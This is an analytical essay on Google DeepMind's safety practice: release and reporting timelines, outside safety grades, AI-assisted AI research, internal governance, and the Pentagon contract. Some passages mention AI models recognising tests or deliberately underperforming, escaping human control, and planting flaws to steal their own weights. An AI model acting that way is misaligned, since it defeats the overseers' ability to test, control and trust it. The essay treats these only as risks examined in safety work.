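Google's framework does not require the company to publish a report on a model. In it, Google says only that it aims to tell governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report on or before the day they deploy a new frontier model.

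### The releases since

| Model | Release and access | Safety documents | Lag from first access | Thresholds reached | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, public | Card 16 April; technical report 17 June | 22 days; 84 days | Cyber alert threshold | Several testers, named months later; UK institute after release |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, paying subscribers | Card 1 August | None | Alert thresholds for weapons and cyber | Unclear |
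| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, public | Framework report, November | 12 days at most | Cyber alert threshold | UK institute, Apollo Research and others, some before release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected cyber defenders; 13 October, everyone | Safety post 13 October; report, October | 13 days for the post; none from public release | No significant speed-up of AI research; others unclear | In all three misuse areas |
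| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected users; 10 November, everyone | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Google took much less time to publish documents about its models after the summer of 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the model's release. Deep Think was also the first model for which Google issued a warning about weapons, because its answers showed enough knowledge of some of the technical steps. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was a separate document on severe risks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have when it was released.

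Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is even longer, at more than 90 pages. It has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. Another section covers whether the model recognised the weapons tests as tests or deliberately did badly on them, since either possibility is one of the main reasons for distrusting a clean result. The report also includes an assessment of how Argon might escape human control, with the key assumptions set out separately. On the day Argon became generally available, Dragan and Popa (2026) explained the company's approach to the public in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

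This is an improvement on the spring of 2025, though Google can't take all the credit, because Californian law had since begun to require timely reports. The improvement is in what Google tells people, which is weaker evidence about how carefully it tests. A company could test thoroughly and report badly, as Google said it had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or write a long report on hurried tests.

The dates of the safety documents for Carbon and Neon, which followed Argon within weeks, are unclear, so the table can't show whether Google kept up Argon's standard. These two releases would be more informative than Argon, because it is harder to document several models well in a row than one flagship model.

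### Two releases that started small

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and said it would keep the model from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It first gave access to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world.

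Releasing Argon first to the people who fix software flaws is meant to give them a head start, which makes sense because a model that can find such a flaw can help someone fix it or exploit it. These defenders got Argon without the usual cyber guardrails (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*), because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use for defence. Limiting access to a few people made the first stage safer, but their version would do more harm if it got into the wrong hands.

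Google did much the same with Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced it on 28 October as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first in the world that month, while only selected users had access. The restricted release is good evidence of caution, since a company that cared only about its position would have opened the model to all its customers on the day of the announcement. Google also restricts Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a smaller model that finds and patches vulnerabilities, to a limited pilot, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*.

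Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon for exactly 13 days before opening it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It did the same with the model's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it opened on 10 November after another 13 days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The matching periods suggest a schedule, because it would be a coincidence for two different models to take the same time if Google had been waiting for defenders to fix the worst flaws or for its safeguards to pass some test.

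Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. A hospital may need longer than that just to install a patch, after someone has found the flaw and written the fix. A schedule can be reasonable, and Google may have been ready to extend it if the defenders found something alarming. It would be stronger evidence of caution if Google set conditions for public release in advance and delayed the release when a model didn't meet them.

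### How outsiders grade the company

The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning group that Aguirre belongs to. The institute's staff collect evidence on a few dozen indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and preparation for existential risk. A panel of independent experts then grades each company on the American school scale, from A (about 4 points) to F (0 points).

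Google DeepMind's grade rose from a C-minus (1.76 points) in July 2025 to a C (2.08) in December 2025. It ranked third both times, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored 2.67 and 2.31 in December. No company got better than a D on existential safety in either edition. Google DeepMind's improvement is consistent with its release record, since Google had published much more about Gemini 3 Pro than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring.

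Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for the July edition, shows the kind of information the experts had. It rates Google's level of detail on biological and chemical risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro as "moderate", with numerical results. It rates Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus as "high", with more than ten evaluations and a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire bioweapons. The sheet measures disclosure, so a company that ran the same trial in secret would get no credit for it.

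SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only companies' published risk management. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 20%, below Meta's 22% and well below Anthropic's 35%. In the Future of Life Institute's index for the same month, Google DeepMind was well ahead of Meta. The company's rank therefore depends partly on whether the assessor grades its published risk management or its wider conduct, and a single grade shouldn't carry much weight.

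Google DeepMind told the Guardian that both reviews failed to take all its safety efforts into account, and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". This is probably true, because Google does a lot of security work that outsiders can't see, and an index based on what companies publish will underrate it. But Google chooses how much to publish, and the assessors can't reasonably give credit for safeguards they can't verify. The objection would also apply to its competitors, two of which published enough to get better grades.

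### What four models in seven weeks can show

When Neon came out, Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth new model in seven weeks. Google could still have tested them all properly, because a company can test several models at the same time. If each model needs six weeks of testing and four come out every seven weeks, then on average between three and four are in testing at once (4 ÷ 7 × 6 ≈ 3.4). A company with enough testers and computers could keep that up indefinitely, but a single team testing one model at a time would have to cut the six weeks to less than two.

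Google may not have needed four full assessments either. It treats different versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and a later version may then need only a lighter check. It is unclear whether the Gemini 4 models share a run. If they do, the main question is whether Carbon needed its own full assessment, since it scored nine points above Argon on Artificial Analysis's index. That looks like a material increase in capability, but Google's rules would require a second full assessment only if Google also believed the increase might undermine its safety argument.

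Rapid releases leave Google less time to learn from how people use each model before it releases the next. Some faults turn up only when millions of people have a model, and Google says that it updates its risk assessments with what it finds after release. The public had Carbon for eight days before Neon came out, so little of what Google learned from Carbon's wider release in that time can have changed how it built or tested Neon. The same was true to a lesser degree of Argon, which the public had for 15 days before Carbon came out. Rapid releases also put more strain on the alert thresholds, which are meant to warn Google before a model reaches a critical level between assessments. Google says in its framework that it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing margin.

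The most useful missing fact is how long testers had with each model. The parliamentarians asked for this in 2025, and Google could provide it in one line of each model card by giving the dates when each group of testers first got the model and when Google decided to release it. If outside testers had Carbon for six weeks before the public did, the autumn's pace would look much less worrying, but if they had it for four days, even a long report would not make up for the short testing time.

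## AI that helps build AI, as a risk and as a source of progress

In November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said one reason Google's models had been improving quickly and coming out so close together was that AI was helping to build them. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. A few months earlier, Hassabis had asked for safeguards to stop people from losing control of it.

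### How much of the work AI does

People use the term for very different amounts of automation. Suppose a team wants the next Gemini model to use less computing power per answer.

| Degree | What AI does in the example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Programs an idea that an engineer has described | Have the idea, test it and judge the result |
| Running experiments | Tries thirty versions overnight and reports which worked | Choose the question and decide what to do next |
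| Choosing directions | Recommends dropping the idea and spending the computing power on another | Set the overall aim and approve the large decisions |
| Closed loop | Does all of this, then trains a successor that does the same | Nothing that the process depends on |

A company can have automated most of its coding but almost none of its decisions about which research directions to pursue. Some speakers also use "recursive self-improvement" only for a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. One executive can therefore truthfully call it years away while another, using the term more broadly, credits it for a model released last month.

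### The warnings

In his July essay, Hassabis called for safeguards to keep self-improving systems under control. The DeepMind Institute names "loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a danger. Both warnings concern a closed or nearly closed loop, not engineers using Gemini to fix bugs.

In a closed loop, each model would design its successor's training and judge whether it had worked, so a flaw in one model's aims could pass to the next. People would have less time at each step to notice such a flaw, and would understand less of what they saw.

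According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, the first systems able to automate all of AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, even without new chips. A fixed stock of chips could prevent this by limiting how many experiments can run at once, and so could the months it may take to train each new model. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both obstacles, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. The length of a training run is therefore not a fixed limit on speed. If the first run took four months and, on a generous assumption, each model halved the time for the next, five generations would fit into eight months, compared with two if the time never shrank.

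Specialists disagree about whether today's use of AI in research is leading to full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes the split at a workshop on the subject. Some observers see AI's growing role in the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with much faster progress and weaker human control. Others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second group has a good case about writing code, since programmers have used programs to produce programs since the first compilers. Its case is weaker for choosing research directions, which compilers have never done.

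AI that helps build AI carries some risk of misalignment even when it isn't part of a closed loop. A model that writes most of a company's code has many chances to plant a flaw in it. Shah says that catching a model planting a flaw to steal its own weights would change his mind about how likely catastrophe is.

### The same loop as an investment

Google also has a large financial interest in self-improvement. The company's strategy chief, Sekhon, told a conference in Berkeley at the start of August that self-improvement was the central investment case for the whole industry's capital spending, 华尔街见闻 reported. He admitted that AI revenue did not yet justify the spending.

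Sekhon described a closed loop in which a model redesigns its own architecture and develops a new model independently. He said that current technology was far from this. AI was already helping to design parts of other models, which he called a precursor and compared to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. He expected the closed loop within the next few years, and his colleague Oriol Vinyals said 2027 or 2028.

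Sekhon also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. Someone can consistently support that and still want the technology. But if the spending pays off only once the loop works, slowing down at that point will be expensive for Google.

### What Google reported in October

The company's most detailed account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, "but humans remain involved".

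The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Another figure is worded unclearly, but it seems to mean that the share of changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September.

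All these figures describe writing code. The 88% is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it counts a corrected typo and a new training algorithm as one change each. An engineer who typed three sentences of guidance and saved a day's work would count as having steered the change, as would one who rewrote most of it.

Faster coding may not speed up the whole project much. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to build a model and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 73% as long as before, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers spend the rest of the time waiting for training runs, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

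Google's other main evidence was an internal index of its models' capabilities. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the index had been rising at a steady rate. It is not clear how Google builds the index, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building one. Google DeepMind funded that work, and two of its researchers, Shah and Albanie, were co-authors.

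A single benchmark is of little use for following progress over several years, because the early models all fail it and the later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predict the model's score as

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

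where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model 0.55 units more capable should score about 75%. A computer finds the values that fit all the scores best, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to the paper, the method could detect a rapid acceleration, but it would take time. If AI doubled the rate of progress, the best models would be about 0.28 units above the old trend after six months, which is more than the gap of about 0.2 that separated the top ten models when the paper came out. After two months they would be only 0.09 units above it, which could easily be chance. The method also reduces ability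 to a single number, so it could miss a model that had improved sharply at AI research and hardly at all at anything else.

Argon scored above the trend on Google's index. According to Decrypt, Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Results from Artificial Analysis give some support to the computing power explanation. On its index, Argon scored 23 points above Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash class and 12 above the latest Flash model. But Google had not released a model larger than Flash for more than seven months, so some of the jump probably comes from returning to a larger model.

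### What Kavukcuoglu said in November

The Financial Times published an interview with Kavukcuoglu on 29 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he said that AI systems now help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu called this a major factor in the models' better quality and faster releases, but he did not say that the process runs on its own. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, uses "significant" where others use "major", so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on either word.

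The tasks he described range from writing code to running experiments, with people in charge of both. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* goes further, reporting that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. If so, AI may have begun to choose between experiments as well as run them. No other account of the interview seems to confirm this, and the claim could mean only that agents schedule jobs that people have approved.

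### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts do conflict a little over Argon. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for a run of models that began with Argon, whereas Google had credited computing power and organisation for Argon's unusually high score. The seven weeks between the accounts can't explain the difference, because Argon was already finished. Something might have changed with the later Gemini 4 models, but even a doubling of the rate of progress would be hard to see so soon.

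Google's and Kavukcuoglu's statements are mostly compatible. Google denied that the whole process had sped up significantly, while Kavukcuoglu said that AI does important parts of it. Both can be true even if AI's contribution is very large, because new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each year's improvement takes twice as much research as the last. If a laboratory's research output stayed the same, its progress would halve. If AI doubled the laboratory's output, progress would continue at the old rate, and the index would show a straight line even though AI had done half the work.

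The steady index is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. It is evidence that AI's help has not outpaced the growing difficulty of research, but it doesn't show that the help is small. It also leaves part of Kavukcuoglu's claim unexplained, because he was describing a faster pace, and help that only kept progress steady would not speed it up. But Google could have released models more often without improving them any faster, and AI that debugs and tunes models would be useful for that.

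The two accounts also had different audiences. If Google had found that Argon made AI progress substantially faster, the model would have reached a critical capability level in the Frontier Safety Framework, and Google would have had to justify the model's safety and consider much tighter security. In a newspaper that investors read, the company has a reason to emphasize faster progress, in a year when Alphabet plans to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure. These incentives don't show that anyone misled the public. The October account deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated, because Google gave figures for it, while the reports of the interview contain no measurement of AI's contribution.

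Evidence from outside Google also suggests that AI does a lot of the work of building AI but cannot yet do all of it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

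Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested a skill closer to choosing research directions. They asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on one technique, and it may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that models' AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

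### The safeguards Google has published

The Frontier Safety Framework has two critical levels for AI research, and the higher one, full automation, is close to a closed loop. The rules for both levels cover risky uses inside the company as well as public release, which matters because a self-improving system could do all its work before any customer saw it. But they leave out "further development", which is the dangerous activity in a closed loop. The internal rule would cover a model building its successor only if Google classed that work as a risky use.

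Google's Argon report also has a section on AI control, which includes monitoring and prevention, and another on whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. These checks suit a model that works as a programmer or research assistant, because they look at what it does as it works.

Kavukcuoglu made a more general promise. According to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), he said that Google would not completely give up human supervision, so that AI far more capable than people would not get out of control. This sets a very low minimum, which Google could meet by having one person read a weekly summary.

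Oversight can also weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. A team with 2,000 minutes a day for reviewing code can spend 20 minutes on each of 100 changes, but only two minutes on each of 1,000. People might still guide 88% of the changes in both cases. Google could make its promise more precise by naming the decisions that a person must always make, such as starting a large training run, and by reporting how long reviewers spend on each change.

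### What would settle the question

Google could measure how much AI speeds up its research by giving similar projects to comparable teams, randomly choosing which teams may use the latest Gemini model, and recording how long each team takes to reach a set result. This would be expensive, and researchers might resent it, but a few dozen projects could show whether AI makes the work 10% faster or three times faster.

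A survey of staff would be easier to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers surveys one of the best current ways to estimate such speed-ups, but criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold gain while publishing almost nothing about how it had asked staff about it. The exact question matters a great deal, because staff who produce four times as much code may not make four times as much progress. Google has not given a comparable figure for Kavukcuoglu's claim.

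Neither method would show whether progress as a whole was accelerating. To measure that, Google could track how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed score on its index. Better research lowers this figure, while buying more chips has no effect on it. If the figure had been halving every year and began to halve every four months, while AI took over more of the work, Kavukcuoglu's explanation would look right and Google's October finding would be out of date. Google might not want competitors to see the data, but it could share the data with outside evaluators.

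## Who at Google can hold a model back

A measurement showing that AI progress had sped up sharply would not slow anything down by itself. Someone at Google with the authority to delay a model would have to decide to do so. Hassabis, Legg and Shah have all described what would worry them, but it is less clear which of them, if any, has that authority.

### Three groups that advise and one that approves

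Google has described four internal groups that consider the risks of its most advanced AI.

| Group | Who is on it | What it does | Stated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs: Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Advises and works with teams |
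| AGI Safety Council | Legg leads it | Studies extreme risks from AGI | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Reviews launches of new models | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Considers AGI's long-term risks and benefits | Gives views and recommendations |

The first two appear in the post by Dragan and colleagues and on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page. Neither description includes a power to block a release. The councils may still have a lot of influence, since Legg is a co-founder and few managers would want to ignore him on AGI, but as advisers they depend on the decision-maker being willing to listen.

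The other two groups appear in Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves releases, so it can presumably refuse them. It may be the internal body that has to accept a safety case under the Frontier Safety Framework. The forum would be much more reassuring if Google named its members and said how many models the forum has refused or delayed.

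If Legg's council concluded that a finished model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it would recommend a delay, and the forum would decide. If the forum still wanted to go ahead, Legg could complain to Pichai or to the AGI Futures Council, which could make another recommendation. Alphabet's board could ultimately replace Pichai, but that would be a clumsy way to settle a dispute about one model.

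### A condition of sale that nobody outside could check

DeepMind's founders once tried to get firmer guarantees. Google reportedly had to agree to create an ethics board when it bought the company in January 2014 (Popular Science, *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*). Hassabis also got a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes.

DeepMind would not say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked several times and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He added that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters.

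Later reports made the board sound powerful. According to an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, summarised in Futurism's *Internal Safeguards*, Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board. The Economist also reported in 2019, according to The Verge, that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created. If that is right, Google had agreed to fund AGI that it would not control.

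Such a promise depends on people who can enforce it. The early investors had sold their shares, at a return of 5,000% according to the 1843 article *DeepMind and Google*, and the founders now worked for the company they were supposed to restrain. The founders could threaten to resign or perhaps sue their employer, but the public had never seen the terms and so could not complain if they were broken.

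The founders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One idea was to give DeepMind non-profit status, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021. Parmy Olson, who broke the story in the Wall Street Journal, reported that a different board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. The Verge identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council.

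Google had reasons to refuse, since it was covering DeepMind's large losses and companies rarely pay for a laboratory they can't direct. The founders' version might not have served the public better. Hassabis has said it would not be right for a few people to take AGI's benefits, but a secret board under his control would have left the decisions to very few people. Still, the founders wanted someone other than Google's management to make the final decisions, and by 2021 they had lost that argument.

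### What Hassabis gave up in August

Since 5 August 2026, Kavukcuoglu has had the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind, a company spokesperson told Reuters (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Pichai, his manager, can presumably overrule him. Hassabis now advises both men as chair, though DeepMind had not traditionally had a chair separate from its executives, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*.

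The company presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for more important work. Pichai wrote in his published memo that Hassabis had been spending a lot of time on people outside the company, and that the two had long discussed a role in which he could focus fully on AGI's future. Hassabis wrote in his own memo that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". This makes sense for someone who thinks that AGI is close and that the institutions to oversee it don't exist, since he can't build them by managing Gemini. He spoke often about such institutions in the autumn, but he had also found time for months of meetings about his standards body while still chief executive.

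Others saw the change as a loss. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that many people had thought Hassabis would be a good steward of Google's ambitions as AI grew more powerful. A senior vice-president had replaced a chief executive, which some employees took as a sign that the laboratory mattered less within Google. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that one engineer called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google replied that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and many of its other leaders would stay in London.

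Cai writes that Hassabis worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet revenue or improved its position in the race, though his allies at Google reject the idea that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu set a different tone in his first memo, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes. He said the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but the lab had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

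There is good evidence that Hassabis had stopped running the laboratory before August, contrary to what both interpretations assume. The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu was already in charge day to day and that the announcement therefore didn't mean much. Two of Cai's sources say that Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project started in 2023. Kavukcuoglu had been reporting directly to Pichai in a second role since June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Hassabis wrote in his memo that the Gemini models are in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

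The change therefore probably made little difference to how Google handles an ordinary release. Hassabis was chief executive when the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks late, and either he did not insist on an earlier date or he failed to get one. In August he lost the power to stop a release himself, which a chief executive keeps even after delegating release decisions. As chair, he has to persuade someone else to stop it. This would matter only in the rare case where Hassabis thought a model too dangerous and Kavukcuoglu did not, but that is when people would most want a cautious person to have authority.

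### Brin, chips and a model that Google did delay

Sergey Brin has no executive title at Google, but he and his co-founder, Larry Page, have long held a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes together. Cai reports that Brin urged the laboratory to move faster at a meeting of hundreds of employees in April. One of Cai's sources says Brin has also used his position to push resources towards recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement. Kavukcuoglu now leads Gemini's development from a desk beside Brin's, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. The piece is a brief on a press report that drew on a dozen people familiar with the company.

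None of this shows that Brin or Kavukcuoglu would ignore a serious warning. But Shah's hopes for alignment depend on safety research getting enough chips. Google's cloud business also wants those chips, and Cai reports that its senior leaders expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with the laboratory over them. Someone has to argue for safety research's share, and Hassabis no longer helps settle these disputes.

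Google has shown that it can hold a model back. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had not released it by August. The model still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai, so the company kept working on it. Google accepted bad press and low morale rather than sell a disappointing product. It delayed the model to improve performance, not safety, but the delay makes it harder to argue that Google could never spend two extra months on safety testing.

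### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

In 2024 Google moved some of its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the company wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

Two years later, in early September 2026, Google moved a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members worried that they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing (Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing the Wall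 Street Journal).

A safety team could benefit from being separate from the developers. Banks keep their risk officers out of the trading department so that traders can't overrule them, and a safety team that answered to Alphabet's board would be more independent than one that answered to Kavukcuoglu. But global affairs presents Google's case to governments, and a finding that a new model is dangerous would make that harder. The team also needs good access to unfinished models, whoever it reports to.

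It is too early to say whether the move has made the testing worse. Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon, which includes sections on weapons tests, came out in October, but much of the work for it may have been done before the move.

### Military work as a test of a promise

The pledge about military use is the best available test of whether a restriction at Google lasts, because it has a long public history and eventually became expensive to keep.

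At first, staff pressure strengthened the restriction. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2026). It also published AI Principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Google removed that language in February 2025. Hassabis and Manyika explained why in a post on the company's blog on 4 February, the day the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework came out. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it as geopolitics grew more complex. They thought democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing those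 values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law instead of listing forbidden uses.

These reasons support working with democratic armed forces more than they support dropping every specific ban. Google could have sold the Pentagon software for planning and logistics and still refused to build weapons. A stronger argument for dropping the bans is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Many people who distrust large technology companies would agree. But this argument relies on the law to rule out the worst uses, and Hassabis says rules about AI go out of date within two years.

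The company's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the AI Principles. After Google removed the weapons ban from those principles, a reviewer who objected to a weapons project had no explicit rule to cite.

Reviewers could still stop some projects. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This is the clearest known case of Google giving up possible revenue after an internal review.

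Two months later, on 27 April, Google amended an existing contract so that the Defense Department could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and apparently requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks (eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*). A spokesperson defended the deal and repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). Even if Google sincerely holds that view, it may have no way to act on it. The Next Web notes that the difference between selling general access and building a particular weapon may mean little on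 a classified network.

Refusing the Pentagon's terms would have hurt Google. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the government had already blacklisted Anthropic in February as a supply-chain risk for keeping its restrictions, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms.

Google therefore kept the restriction while it had little to lose by doing so, and dropped it under pressure from rivals and a powerful customer. A safety hold on a frontier model would face the same pressures. But reasonable people disagree about whether a company should arm a democracy, while nobody at Google wants to release a model that kills large numbers of people, and Google would itself suffer from such a disaster. The military record is therefore a better guide to cases in which the danger is disputed than to cases in which everyone at Google can see it.

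### What staff can do

In a letter published the day Google amended the contract, hundreds of its AI researchers asked Pichai to refuse classified work. They wrote that they knew "that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). The letter later passed 600 signatures. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, defended the contract the day after the letter came out (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026), and this time the company did not back down.

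Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, had tried for months to stop the deal from inside. Writing as turntrout, he says that he asked many senior and respected people to act and that "Nearly all declined". Nolan adds that Turner tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Turner resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist there, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

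The protest failed at a time when staff should have had unusual bargaining power, since Google was losing some of its best-known researchers to rivals and offering others large bonuses to stay. Dean left in August to start a company. He told the New York Times that his new firm might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, and that it had more freedom to do so because it was not part of a public company.

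In May a group of employees in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. In those talks the two sides have disagreed about which staff the union would represent, though Google says it is negotiating in good faith. The union might get a better hearing for its members' objections, but if it has to rely on compulsory recognition, British law guarantees it bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Management would still decide who may use Gemini and when a new model is safe to release.
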